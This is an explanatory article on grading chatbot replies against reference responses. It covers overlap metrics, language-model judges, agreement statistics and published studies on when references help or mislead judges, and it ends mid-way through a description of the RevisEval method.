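# Grading dialogue models against a reference response: how it works, when it misleads, and what to use instead

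## What it means to grade a reply against a reference response

Dialogue models are the language models that write replies to users' messages in chatbots such as ChatGPT. One common way to measure the quality of their replies is to grade them against a reference response. The evaluator obtains a good reply to each test message in advance, from a person or another model, and then compares the tested model's reply with it. The reference response is much like a teacher's answer key, except that most messages in a conversation have many good replies and the reference is just one of them.

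The evaluator usually wants to know whether the model follows instructions, meaning that it does what the user asked and respects the user's conditions. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey of the field, describes two ways in which people test this. They judge whether a single reply to an instruction is acceptable, or they decide which of two replies satisfies the instruction better. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give their graders a strict standard, under which a reply does not precisely follow the instruction if it contains unrelated information or leaves any requirement unmet.

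In dialogue, an instruction may also refer to earlier turns. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. In one, the user requests a travel blog post about Hawaii, then tells the model to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The rewrite fails if its sentences start with other letters, even if it is full of accurate detail about Hawaii.

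The *candidate reply* is the reply being graded. The *reference response* is the reply that the evaluator prepared as an example of a good answer. The *judge* is a language model that grades candidate replies. Grading is *reference-based* when the judge, or a simpler program in its place, is given the reference response, and *reference-free* when the judge reads only the conversation and one or more candidate replies.

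### Four uses of a reference response

For the instruction "Name the capital of Australia in one word", an evaluator might write the reference response "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The evaluator can use this reference in four ways.

The oldest way to grade a reply against a reference response is to compute how similar the two texts are, without using a judge. A program either counts the words or word sequences the texts share, or converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding and measures how close the two embeddings are. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

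An evaluator can ask a judge whether the reply is correct or incorrect. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, write this as V = J(P), where the prompt P contains the question, the candidate reply and the reference response, and the judge J returns a verdict V of True or False. For the Canberra question, the judge needs only one fact from the reference sentence.

Many replies are better or worse by degrees, so the judge can score them on a scale. With one MT-Bench prompt, the judge compares the candidate reply with the reference, identifies and corrects any mistakes, and then rates the reply from 1 to 10.

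A reference response can also help a judge choose between two candidate replies. Shi and colleagues asked 11 open models which of two candidates followed the instruction better, and gave them a reference written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. The judges agreed with human annotators 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% with the researchers' own reference-free prompt. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gain with human-written references, which raised a Llama-3.1-70B judge's agreement with human annotators from 66.2% to 67.9%.

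How good the reference has to be depends on whether the evaluator wants a verdict on correctness or a similarity score. To judge a reply about the capital of Australia, the evaluator needs a reference that contains the right city. A similarity score also depends on the reference's length and wording, so the same replies would get different grades if the reference were written in another style.

### The baseline reply, which also goes by the name of reference

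Some benchmarks use the word "reference" for something else. *AlpacaEval*, a widely used test of instruction following, compares each tested model's replies with those of a fixed model. A judge picks the better of the two replies to each instruction, and the tested model's score is its share of wins. The documentation calls the fixed model the "reference model" and its replies "reference outputs", but elsewhere the same model is called the "baseline". It was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in the first version and is GPT-4 Turbo in AlpacaEval 2.0. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes AlpacaEval 2.0 as "reference-free", which is also correct because the judge isn't told that the fixed model's reply is a good one.

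*Baseline reply* is a clearer name for the competing model's reply. Beating it proves little about correctness, because both replies can be wrong. If the question asks for Australia's capital, the baseline reply is "Sydney" and the candidate reply is "Melbourne", the judge may still declare a winner. Lyu and colleagues have their judge compare each candidate reply with a baseline reply from Llama-3.1-405B, and also give it a human-written reference response.

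### Why shared words make a poor grade

The simplest similarity score is word-overlap F1. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here are three replies to the Canberra instruction, with "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as the reference response.

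| Candidate reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right city? | One word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 | no | no |
| Canberra | 1/1 | 1/6 | 0.29 | yes | yes |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 6/6 | 6/6 | 1.00 | yes | no |

The only reply that follows the user's instruction gets the lowest score. The formula gives "of" the same weight as the city's name, so a wrong reply gets five sixths of the credit for repeating the question's wording. The formula also compares only the words in the reply and the reference. It doesn't use the instruction, so the reference response gets a perfect score against itself even though it breaks the one-word rule.

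Some of the blame belongs to the reference. Had the evaluator written "Canberra", the one-word reply would score 1.00, the full sentence about Canberra 0.29 and the one about Sydney 0. But this repair works because the question has a one-word answer. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Instruct*, give a case where nothing of the kind is available: a user wants an idea for the weekend, the reference response recommends sports, and the candidate reply recommends dinner with friends. The reply is perfectly good, and it would get very low marks from word overlap and from embeddings alike. Embeddings forgive a paraphrase, but dinner is not a paraphrase of sports. (Nor would one expect them to separate Canberra from Sydney very sharply, two Australian cities in the same sentence.)

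### From overlap metrics to judges

These metrics came from fields where they made more sense. BLEU (2002) counts shared word sequences and was a tool for machine translation. ROUGE (2004) did a similar job for summaries, and BERTScore, from around 2020, compares embeddings. Two good translations or summaries of the same text tend to share many words because they have to stay close to it, but two good replies to someone asking for weekend suggestions don't have to.

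Researchers therefore turned to language models as judges, which can read the instruction as well as the replies. Lyu and colleagues compared such a judge with ROUGE and embedding similarity on 438 instructions in 11 categories, from brainstorming to fact checking. Each method chose between two replies, and they measured how often its choice matched the majority of three human annotators. ROUGE matched 60.3% of the time, embedding similarity 62.5%, and the Llama-3.1-70B judge without a reference 66.2%. A fourth human annotator matched the other three 67.0% of the time. The judge did about as well as a person, but its lead over methods that need much less compute was modest. On fact checking, embedding similarity beat it, 71.5% to 69.0%.

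Matching by surface form is still in use, and it can score models far too low. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on 15 tasks that have definite answers. A program extracted each model's final answer and compared it with the reference by exact match, by a version of ROUGE or, in mathematics, with a checker for equivalent expressions. On tasks where the answer sits in a given passage, this method scored Google's Gemma-3 4B about 31 points lower than a language-model judge did. The judge's verdicts agreed with human ones 97.5% of the time. The program found a final answer in nearly every reply, but correct answers were often too wordy to match the reference. On multiple-choice questions, another model, Qwen-3 32B, fell 18 places in the ranking.

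An evaluator who only wants to rank models on questions with short factual answers may not need a judge model. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) graded nine models on trivia questions with short reference answers. A crude rule that accepts any reply containing one of the reference answers ranked the models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

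Zheng and colleagues added reference responses to MT-Bench because wrong replies to mathematics questions misled the judge, an early 2023 version of GPT-4. The benchmark has 80 two-turn conversations in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics, reasoning and coding, and its standard prompts do not include a reference. In one example, a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, and the two candidate replies put the total at $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly listed the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second reply correct. When the researchers gave it the same problem without the replies, it correctly answered $280.

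They then tested three prompts on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of replies in both orders, and counted how often it called an incorrect reply correct. With the standard prompt, this happened in 14 of 20 cases. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading reduced this to 6, and in several of those it repeated a candidate's mistake in its own solution. For the third prompt, they had GPT-4 answer the question separately, without seeing the candidate replies, and then gave it that answer as the reference response for judging, which reduced the failures to 3 of 20.

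Twenty cases is a tiny sample, and a leading model of 2026 would not get the price of ten books wrong. The mechanism is still interesting because the judge wrote the reference itself, so the reference contained nothing the judge could not work out. It helped because the judge solved the problem without seeing the wrong replies.

The references in MT-Bench mostly cover mathematics, coding and reasoning, as *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) notes, and some contain errors. That paper used the benchmark with GPT-4 as judge, and also checked the grades by hand because GPT-4 sometimes marked wrong replies as right or right ones as wrong. LMSYS, the group that built MT-Bench, gave a similar warning about mathematics and reasoning when it announced the benchmark in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023).

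### How to measure the grader

To find out how far to trust a judge, the evaluator has people grade a sample of the same replies and compares the verdicts. Suppose human annotators and a judge each accept or reject 200 replies, with this (invented) result:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans accept | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Humans reject | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

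The simplest measure is human agreement, the share of replies on which the two verdicts match. Here it is (126 + 36) / 200, or 81%, which is only 11 percentage points above the 70% a judge would reach by accepting every reply.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. The humans accept 70% of the replies and the judge accepts 75%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would accept 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time and both would reject 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time, which makes 60% agreement by chance. Kappa divides the actual agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.81 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.525. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Thakur and colleagues prefer a similar measure, Scott's pi, because statisticians have found theoretical faults in kappa. Scott's pi for this table is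 0.52. The correction matters in practice because, in their trivia experiment, judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of replies could still give a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the judge's accuracy on good replies and its accuracy on bad ones. The judge accepts 126 of the 140 good replies (90%) and rejects 36 of the 60 bad ones (60%), so its balanced accuracy is 75%, where chance is 50%. The 60% rate is alarming because it means the judge accepts 40% of the bad replies.

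Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing a judge by its balanced accuracy, because agreement and kappa both shift with the mix of good and bad replies in the sample. If the judge from the table graded 180 good replies and 20 bad ones with the same error rates as before, agreement would rise to 87% and kappa would fall to 0.41, but balanced accuracy would stay at 75%. In their 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% when choosing by agreement.

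If a judge accepts 90% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, and a share x of a model's replies is good, the judge will on average accept 0.9x + 0.4(1 − x) of the model's replies. A model with 70% good replies then scores 75%, and one with 50% scores 65%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 10. Even so, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

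All of these measures treat the human verdict as correct, which is safer for some tasks than for others. On the trivia questions, Thakur and colleagues' annotators agreed with their own majority 98.5% of the time, so a judge at 81% would be poor. Pairs of human experts choosing the better of two MT-Bench replies agreed 81% of the time with ties left out, and GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time. An evaluator needs to know how often people agree with each other on the same replies before deciding whether 81% is good.

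## Deciding whether one reference can stand for all good replies

Before preparing a reference response, the evaluator has to decide whether the instruction has one acceptable answer or many. All good replies to the question about Australia's capital contain Canberra, but good replies to "What should I look for when buying a car?" may have nothing in common. One person might write about rust and service history, another about running costs and boot size. If the first reply becomes the reference, a judge that follows it strictly will mark down the second, even though it is just as good.

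Many instructions fall in between. A request to summarise an article in one sentence fixes the length and rules out invented facts, but lets the writer choose which facts to include. A reference response shows one good choice, but a judge can't tell from it which facts every good summary needs and which ones the reference's writer happened to like.

### Where a reference helped and where it hurt

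Lyu and colleagues found a small overall gain with human-written references, but the effect varied widely between their 11 categories of task. They took instructions and human-written replies for eight everyday categories from an existing dataset, and hired experts to write both for three categories about scientific texts. For each of the 438 instructions, they sampled replies from four models out of a pool of 32 and paired each reply with the baseline reply, for a total of 1,752 pairs. Two of the four replies were longer than the baseline and two were shorter, so a judge could not do well just by favouring longer replies.

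Four annotators, from a group of 16 who had passed a qualifying test, compared each pair of replies and chose the better one or a tie. They spent about three minutes on each pair and never saw the human-written reference. Seeing it could have biased their choices in the same direction as the judge's, which would have raised agreement even if the reference was bad.

The researchers compared the judge with the majority of three annotators, leaving out each of the four in turn, and averaged the results. This measure is called *leave-one-out agreement*. If the annotators chose A, A, A and B, a judge that chose A matches the majority all four times and scores 100%. If they split evenly between A and B, it matches twice and scores 50%.

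The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B, the best of the four judges, as percentages. The last column is the left-out annotator's score. The rows are ordered from the largest gain with a reference to the largest loss.

| Task | Judge alone | Judge with reference | Embedding similarity | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed question answering | 64.8 | 73.0 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 74.3 |
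| Generation | 64.1 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| Extraction | 69.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 73.8 |
| Multi-document synthesis | 63.5 | 66.0 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| Classification | 66.0 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 69.8 |
| Rewriting | 73.4 | 75.4 | 64.8 | 69.9 |
| Summarisation | 68.0 | 66.9 | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Brainstorming | 65.3 | 62.5 | 48.4 | 62.6 |
| Open question answering | 58.5 | 55.3 | 60.5 | 59.5 |
| Fact checking | 69.0 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
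| All | 66.2 | 67.9 | 62.5 | 67.0 |

The largest gain came in closed question answering, where the user supplies a text and asks something that the text answers. The reference made results worse in brainstorming, which includes the question about buying a car. Two other categories didn't follow the expected pattern. Generation, which includes requests such as "Write a poem about tacos", gained six points with the reference, while fact checking lost five even though it should have definite answers.

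The judge's instructions may explain the poems. The judge had to use the human reply to check whether a candidate kept to the requested format and length and used natural language. A poem can serve as an example of what the user wanted even if other poems would also be right.

The drop in fact checking seems to be specific to this judge. The other three (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and a much smaller Llama) gained between 2.8 and 4.7 points on those pairs when given the reference. The contrast between closed questions and brainstorming is more consistent across judges. On closed questions, three of the four judges gained at least four points, and only the smallest lost points. In brainstorming, no judge gained more than a tenth of a point. But each category has only about 160 pairs on average, so the 2.8 points lost in brainstorming amount to four or five pairs.

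The researchers then built a composite grader that uses, in each category, whichever of the three automatic methods agreed best with people. It gives the judge the reference in seven categories, leaves it out in brainstorming and summarisation, and uses embedding similarity for open questions and fact checking. The composite reached 69.4% agreement, against 67.9% for giving the judge the reference everywhere. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose the methods on the same pairs they used to measure the result. An evaluator who copies the idea should choose the methods on one half of the data and measure agreement on the other.

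The composite also scored above the 67.0% agreement between people, but the scoring favors the judge when annotators are tied. If they split two against two, each person disagrees with the majority of the other three, so people score 0% on that pair, while any judge that picks one of the two verdicts scores 50%. The human figure is therefore not an upper limit for judges, but it is still useful for comparing categories. People agreed least on open questions and brainstorming, and most on numerical reasoning and extraction. Low agreement in a category suggests that one reference may not be enough.

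### A correct reference that made the judge worse

The annotators in that experiment chose between two replies, whereas the judge in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) had to find the wrong sentences in news summaries. The summaries came from FRANK, a public collection in which people have labelled each sentence as factually right or wrong. The researchers gave the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 310 summaries with 320 wrong sentences and 312 correct ones, and changed only what it read alongside each summary. The reference was a correct, human-written summary of the same article.

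| Read alongside the summary | Wrong sentences caught | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Source article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Source article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without the article, the judge flagged nearly every sentence, and adding the reference didn't help. Providing the article cut false alarms from 80% to 31%, but adding the reference to the article raised them to 70%. The judge also caught more of the wrong sentences, but only because it was flagging most sentences, including correct ones.

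Kumar and colleagues think the problem is that a reference summary leaves things out. Suppose an article about a flood reports that 200 people left their homes, that a bridge closed, and that the mayor promised repairs by spring. The reference summary includes only the first two facts. If a candidate summary mentions the mayor's promise, the judge marks it as unsupported because it isn't in the reference, even though it is in the article.

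That explains the false alarms from the judge that had only the reference. A judge that also had the article could have looked up the mayor's promise. The researchers suggest that it relied on the reference because comparing two summaries of similar length and shape is easier than searching the article for the right passage, which may not exist. They present this as an interpretation. They measured a false-alarm rate of 70% with both texts, much closer to the 85% with the reference alone than to the 31% with the article alone.

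The result held up in a repeat of the two conditions that include a reference, with balanced accuracies of 0.619 and 0.627 for the article and reference together. But it comes from one judge and one collection of summaries. The judge also read everything three times, and any error it reported even once counted, which raises false alarms in every row of the table.

Shi and colleagues got a more encouraging result with summaries. They gave their 11 judges fairly detailed instructions for using the reference, and the judges' accuracy in choosing the better of two summaries rose from 71.0% to 74.5%. The two findings are compatible because a judge that wrongly flags true sentences in both summaries can still pick the better one, though it will do badly at listing the errors. To find which sentences are wrong, an evaluator should give the judge the source and leave out the reference.

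On questions with a single answer, the judge was more accurate with the reference than with the source. Kumar and colleagues used 500 questions from another public dataset, HaluEval, which supplies a correct answer and a plausible false one for each. The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645 with only the question and the candidate answer, 0.852 when it also had a passage of background knowledge, and 0.919 when it had the reference answer instead of the passage. Two repeat runs with the reference gave 0.922 and 0.920.

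Part of this gain arises because the correct candidates repeat the reference, which makes them easy for the judge to accept. It wrongly flagged only 4.4% of them. The false answers give a fairer comparison. The judge caught 88.2% of them with the reference and 85.0% with the passage. This gain of about three points comes from the same single judge, in a test the researchers added after their planned experiments.

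They also found that a judge with no reference may supply one of its own. With neither passage nor reference, the judge flagged 54% of the correct answers when it could read the question, but only 20% when it read the answer alone. Reading the question may have led it to think of an answer and hold the candidate to that. (The two prompts also differed in wording, so this is a guess.)

### One correct answer, several correct replies

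Even a short factual question can have correct answers that the evaluator did not think of. If the question is who discovered the structure of DNA and the reference is "James Watson", the reply "Francis Crick" doesn't match, though it isn't wrong. References also go out of date, for instance when a country gets a new prime minister.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check the facts in models' answers to such questions and compared their verdicts with reference-based ones. Exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Language-model judges make fewer mistakes, but most of their mistakes are also rejections of correct answers. Over 624 answers, a judge given the references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5, and most of the wrong rejections came from incomplete references.

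A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Feng and colleagues used this principle to build a grader that accepts an answer matching a reference unless the answer also contains a material error, and otherwise consults evidence from Wikipedia. On fresh questions, its balanced error (the error-rate counterpart of balanced accuracy, where lower is better) was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best judge that had only the references. The new grader improved by rejecting fewer correct answers, though it accepted somewhat more wrong ones.

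### References for later turns

In a conversation, the right reply also depends on what the model has already said. A reference response to the user's second message follows a particular first reply, and the tested model may have given a different one.

Suppose a user asks for a soup for six guests, then adds that one of them can't eat dairy and asks what to change. In the evaluator's reference conversation, the first reply is a recipe for leek and potato soup with cream, and the second advises replacing the cream with coconut milk. The tested model suggests a dairy-free lentil soup, then tells the user that nothing needs to change. This is correct, but a judge that compares only the second replies will find the advice about cream missing. If another model suggests the same lentil soup and then advises replacing the cream with coconut milk, its second reply matches the reference but makes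 no sense, because the soup has no cream.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) calls turns like this *referential*, meaning that the right reply depends on something found only in the assistant's previous reply. Only some MT-Bench follow-ups are referential. In one mathematics conversation, the user defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, asks for f(2), and then asks for an x such that f(x) = 0. The only real solution is x = 2, whatever the model said first, so a reference works. No single reference works for the instruction to rewrite the Hawaii blog post, because every model has a different post to rewrite.

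Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used a language model to classify users' messages in real conversations, and it classed 36.4% of follow-up messages as self-contained. Some of the rest depend only on what the user wrote earlier, so they aren't a problem for references. Others depend on the model's earlier replies. For example, one user asked for citations and then complained that the second one was not working, and nobody can write a reference response to that complaint without seeing the list.

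The simplest remedy is to give every model the same conversation history. *MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of conversations with up to ten turns, does this and tests only the reply to the last message. A reference written for that history then applies to every model's reply.

The drawback is that the model no longer has to work from its own earlier replies. Huang and colleagues describe a model that wrote code for one method of plotting data and, when the user asked for another method, carried over a setting that caused a bug. It wrote correct code when the earlier reply was removed. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared histories that the tested models generated themselves with histories from GPT-5.5, and the scores changed. On one kind of task, most models scored higher with the fixed history, apparently because their own earlier replies had contained outdated information. A fixed history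 will hide this weakness, so it is better suited to grading single replies than to testing how well a model performs over a long conversation.

Zheng and colleagues took a different approach in MT-Bench. Their judge reads the whole reference conversation alongside the candidate's whole conversation, then grades the second reply. In the soup example, the judge could use this context to recognize that the cream belongs to the other recipe. But their prompt has the judge start by comparing the reply with the reference, so it is worth checking on a few conversations whether the judge allows for a different first reply.

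### A test to run on a prompt

To find out whether one reference can stand for all good replies to a prompt, evaluators can ask two people who know the subject to each write a reply independently. If the prompt comes later in a conversation, both should write from the same history. The evaluators then list the points in each reply and mark those that appear in both.

With the capital of Australia, the two experts share the whole answer, and either reply will do as the reference. With the question about buying a car, they might both recommend a test drive and a look at the service history, and differ on everything else. The evaluator should then ask whether a reply without those two points would be a bad one. If so, they can go into the reference, with a note to the judge that the rest is up to the writer. Two poems about tacos will share little besides the tacos, and for such prompts the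 evaluator is better off comparing replies in pairs or using a rubric. (With a tutor, the answer that both experts know may be the very thing that a good reply holds back.)

The evaluator can also use the same replies to test the judge, by having it grade each expert's reply with the other expert's as the reference. If a third person has confirmed that all the replies are good, every rejection is a mistake. Suppose two experts each answer 20 prompts, and the judge rejects 12 of the 40 replies with a reference but only 2 without one. The reference has then raised the share of good replies rejected from 5% to 30%, and the evaluator should drop it for the prompts where the rejections occurred.

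Two experts can write the same reply even when other replies would also be good. For example, both may write 7 when asked to name a prime number below 20, although there are eight correct answers. After comparing the replies, the evaluator should therefore ask each expert whether a reply with different content could be just as good.

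## Where the reference response comes from and how good it must be

An evaluator can get reference responses in five ways. An expert can write them, or a person can correct a model's drafts. A model stronger than the judge can write them with no human check, or the judge can write its own. Finally, a model can revise each candidate reply, and the revision serves as the reference for that reply alone.

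Suppose an evaluator wants to grade ten models on 160 questions, which makes 1,600 replies. The judge has to grade all 1,600 with or without references, so the table shows only the work that the references add.

| Who writes the reference | Human work | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | write 160 replies | none |
| A model, with human correction | check 160 drafts and repair the bad ones | 160 |
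| A stronger model | none | 160 |
| The judge | none | 160 |
| A model that revises the candidate reply | none | 1,600 |

Having people write the references is the slow part. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance experts write 160 questions with references. Each took about an hour, which adds up to four working weeks for one person. A model could write 160 replies in minutes, but some of them would be wrong.

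### What a wrong reference does to a right reply

GPT-4 wrote the references in MT-Bench. After the company Inflection AI warned of errors, Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references for the mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

One question asks for the area of a triangle with vertices (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 chose the right formula:

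Area = ½ × |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

The three products are 0 × (1 − 3) = 0, −1 × (3 − 0) = −3 and 3 × (0 − 1) = −3. They add up to −6, so the area is 3. GPT-4 wrote the second product as +3, got a total of 0, and concluded that the points lie on one line. A sketch would have exposed the mistake, because (−1, 1) is not on the line y = x that passes through (0, 0) and (3, 3).

Now suppose that one model replies that the area is 3, and another makes the same mistake as GPT-4 and replies 0. A judge that follows the reference fails the first model and passes the second. It also fails a model that replies 6, so the faulty reference doesn't help weak models in general. It helps those that repeat GPT-4's mistakes and penalizes models that answer correctly.

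If all 15 faulty references had the wrong final answer and the judge always followed them, a model with 40 correct replies would score 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. The actual drop in score is probably smaller, partly because judges sometimes disregard a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training, as *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found.

### Questions that the judge cannot answer

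A judge that can solve a problem might not need a reference, so Krumdick and colleagues looked separately at the problems it can't solve. They corrected the 15 faulty references and added the finance questions, which they call BFF-Bench (Business and Finance Fundamentals). In one finance question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the user asks how this affects her 2023 accounts under the accounting standard IFRS 16. The reference spreads the $21,000 over two years, or $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months of 2023. She has paid only $3,000, so she must record the remaining $4,875 as owed.

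Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 replies. Three people graded each reply as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and a mistake anywhere in a reply made the whole reply incorrect. The researchers dropped the replies without a clear majority, which left 1,036. Five of the six models then judged replies with no reference, with their own reply as the reference, or with the human reference. Since the judges had already answered the questions, the researchers knew which questions each judge had got wrong.

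The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). The numbers are from the April 2026 version of the paper.

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own reply | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

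GPT-4o was not much better than chance at grading answers to the questions it had got wrong until it had the human reference. The overall figure of 0.47 doesn't show this because GPT-4o could answer most of the questions. An evaluator who checks only the overall agreement will therefore overrate the judge on the hardest questions, which separate the best models.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, had 0.21, 0.24 and 0.67 in the last row. The other two rows barely changed. GPT-4o's own reply looked slightly better than no reference in one version and slightly worse in the other, but neither difference means much because the margins of error are above 0.1. The large gain from the human reference appears in both versions and with a second set of prompts (0.10, 0.10 and 0.67).

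The first version also reports a test in which the judge had to pick the correct reply from two. Giving GPT-4o its own reference raised its agreement from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.14 on questions it couldn't.

A good reference can also make up for a weak judge. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 overall with human references, while GPT-4o, a much larger model, reached 0.52 with its own references. Both models are from 2024. A leading model of 2026 would answer many more of the questions correctly, and the finding would then apply to the harder questions it gets wrong.

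The design gives the human references an advantage, because the graders could see them and had to grade as if they were correct, even after finding an error. Some of the agreement between the judge and the graders therefore comes from using the same reference. (Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the reference from their annotators.) The experts checked each BFF-Bench reference at least twice, so errors in the references are unlikely to explain a jump from 0.16 to 0.81, but the true gain may be somewhat smaller.

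Even repeated checking misses some errors. One BFF-Bench question gives the value of some property as $550,750,000, while its reference calculates with $550,744,248.99. Both numbers lead to a final answer of 34.53%, but the guidelines said to reject a reply whose intermediate steps disagree with the reference, so a strict grader could fail a model for using the number in the question.

### Whether a person has to write it

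Krumdick and colleagues also asked whether human references work because people wrote them or because they are correct. In the first version of the paper, they compared five conditions on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's reply, which people had graded correct | 0.61 |
| Reference for a different question | 0.50 |
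| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then altered to be wrong | 0.21 |

The gap between the first two is within the margin of error. A reference for a different question did no harm, presumably because the judges could tell it was irrelevant, but a plausible but wrong reference was much worse than none. The researchers conclude that a model can write the references as long as people verify them.

This is good advice, but the experiment makes verification look easier than it is. The people who approved GPT-4o's replies already had a human-written reference to compare them with. An evaluator who has only a model's draft can easily miss a mistake such as a sign error in an otherwise correct formula. It is safer for the evaluator to solve the problem before reading the draft. This takes longer, but it still saves the time of writing a full explanation.

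Who writes the reference seems to matter more for everyday instructions, where correctness is only part of a good reply. Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment with references written by GPT-4 Turbo instead of people. All four judges agreed with people more often when the reference was human-written, but ROUGE and embedding similarity did better with GPT-4 Turbo's references.

The researchers attribute the second result to language models writing like one another. The candidates were all model-written, so a model's reference resembles them in wording and sentence structure, which gives a similarity score more overlap to measure. The researchers suggest that a human reply helps the judges by adding a perspective that the two candidates lack. The human reply helps only as background, however. When the judges compared the candidates directly with the human replies, every judge strongly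 preferred the candidates.

An evaluator who can't pay for human references may hope that references from a stronger model will work nearly as well. Shi and colleagues tested this with their 11 open judges. With a simple prompt and no reference, the judges picked the reply that people preferred 72.3% of the time. This rose to 73.3% when each judge wrote its own reference, and was only slightly higher, at 74.0%, when GPT-4o wrote it. It rose much more, to 79.1%, when the prompt also explained how to use GPT-4o's reference.

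### When the judge writes its own

GPT-4 judged answers to the mathematics questions in MT-Bench better when it had a reference it had written itself. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, offer some evidence on why this can work. They tested 11 judges on several kinds of task, including MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. When Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, judged answers to exam questions it had answered correctly itself, it still accepted about 40% of the wrong ones. All 11 judges accepted more answers than were correct.

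Comparing the candidate's answer with its own makes the judge rely more on its ability to answer the question. Across the tasks, Lin and colleagues found that this raised the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly by about 0.35. But when the judge's own answer is wrong, it may reject a correct answer for being different. On MMLU Pro, self-generated references beat ordinary judging only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly, a threshold the researchers expect to vary between datasets.

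On harder questions, using the judge's own answer as the reference can make its grading much less accurate. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected wrong replies to GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and had GPT-4o correct each one using the official solution. The judge then had to tell the corrected reply from the wrong one without seeing the solution, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o chose correctly 69.4% of the time with no reference and 60.3% with its own answer as the reference. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 68.6% to 55.8%.

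Before using references written by the judge itself, an evaluator should have the judge answer a sample of the questions and have a person mark the answers. If many are wrong, the evaluator needs another source of references. A judge may also favor its own replies when it is one of the models being tested. In experiments by Krumdick and colleagues, judges were more likely to pass their own wrong replies than other models' wrong replies, and the gap was especially large when they used their own references or none.

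### Revising the candidate reply into a reference

A correct reference can still be a poor match for the reply. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the right "word group" for "Happy, Joyful". One candidate replies "Happy -> Emotions", and the other replies "Emotions". GPT-4 wrote a reference that described "Happy" and "Joyful" as synonyms, which is a reasonable answer to a different reading of the question. As judge, GPT-4 then criticized both candidates for not mentioning synonyms and chose the first, although people preferred the second.

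Their method, RevisEval, builds the reference out of the candidate reply. For a single reply it has two steps.

1. A model R receives the instruction x, the candidate reply y and the grading criteria a, and rewrites the reply to meet the criteria better: r* = R(y | x, a). If the reply is already good enough, it should return it unchanged.
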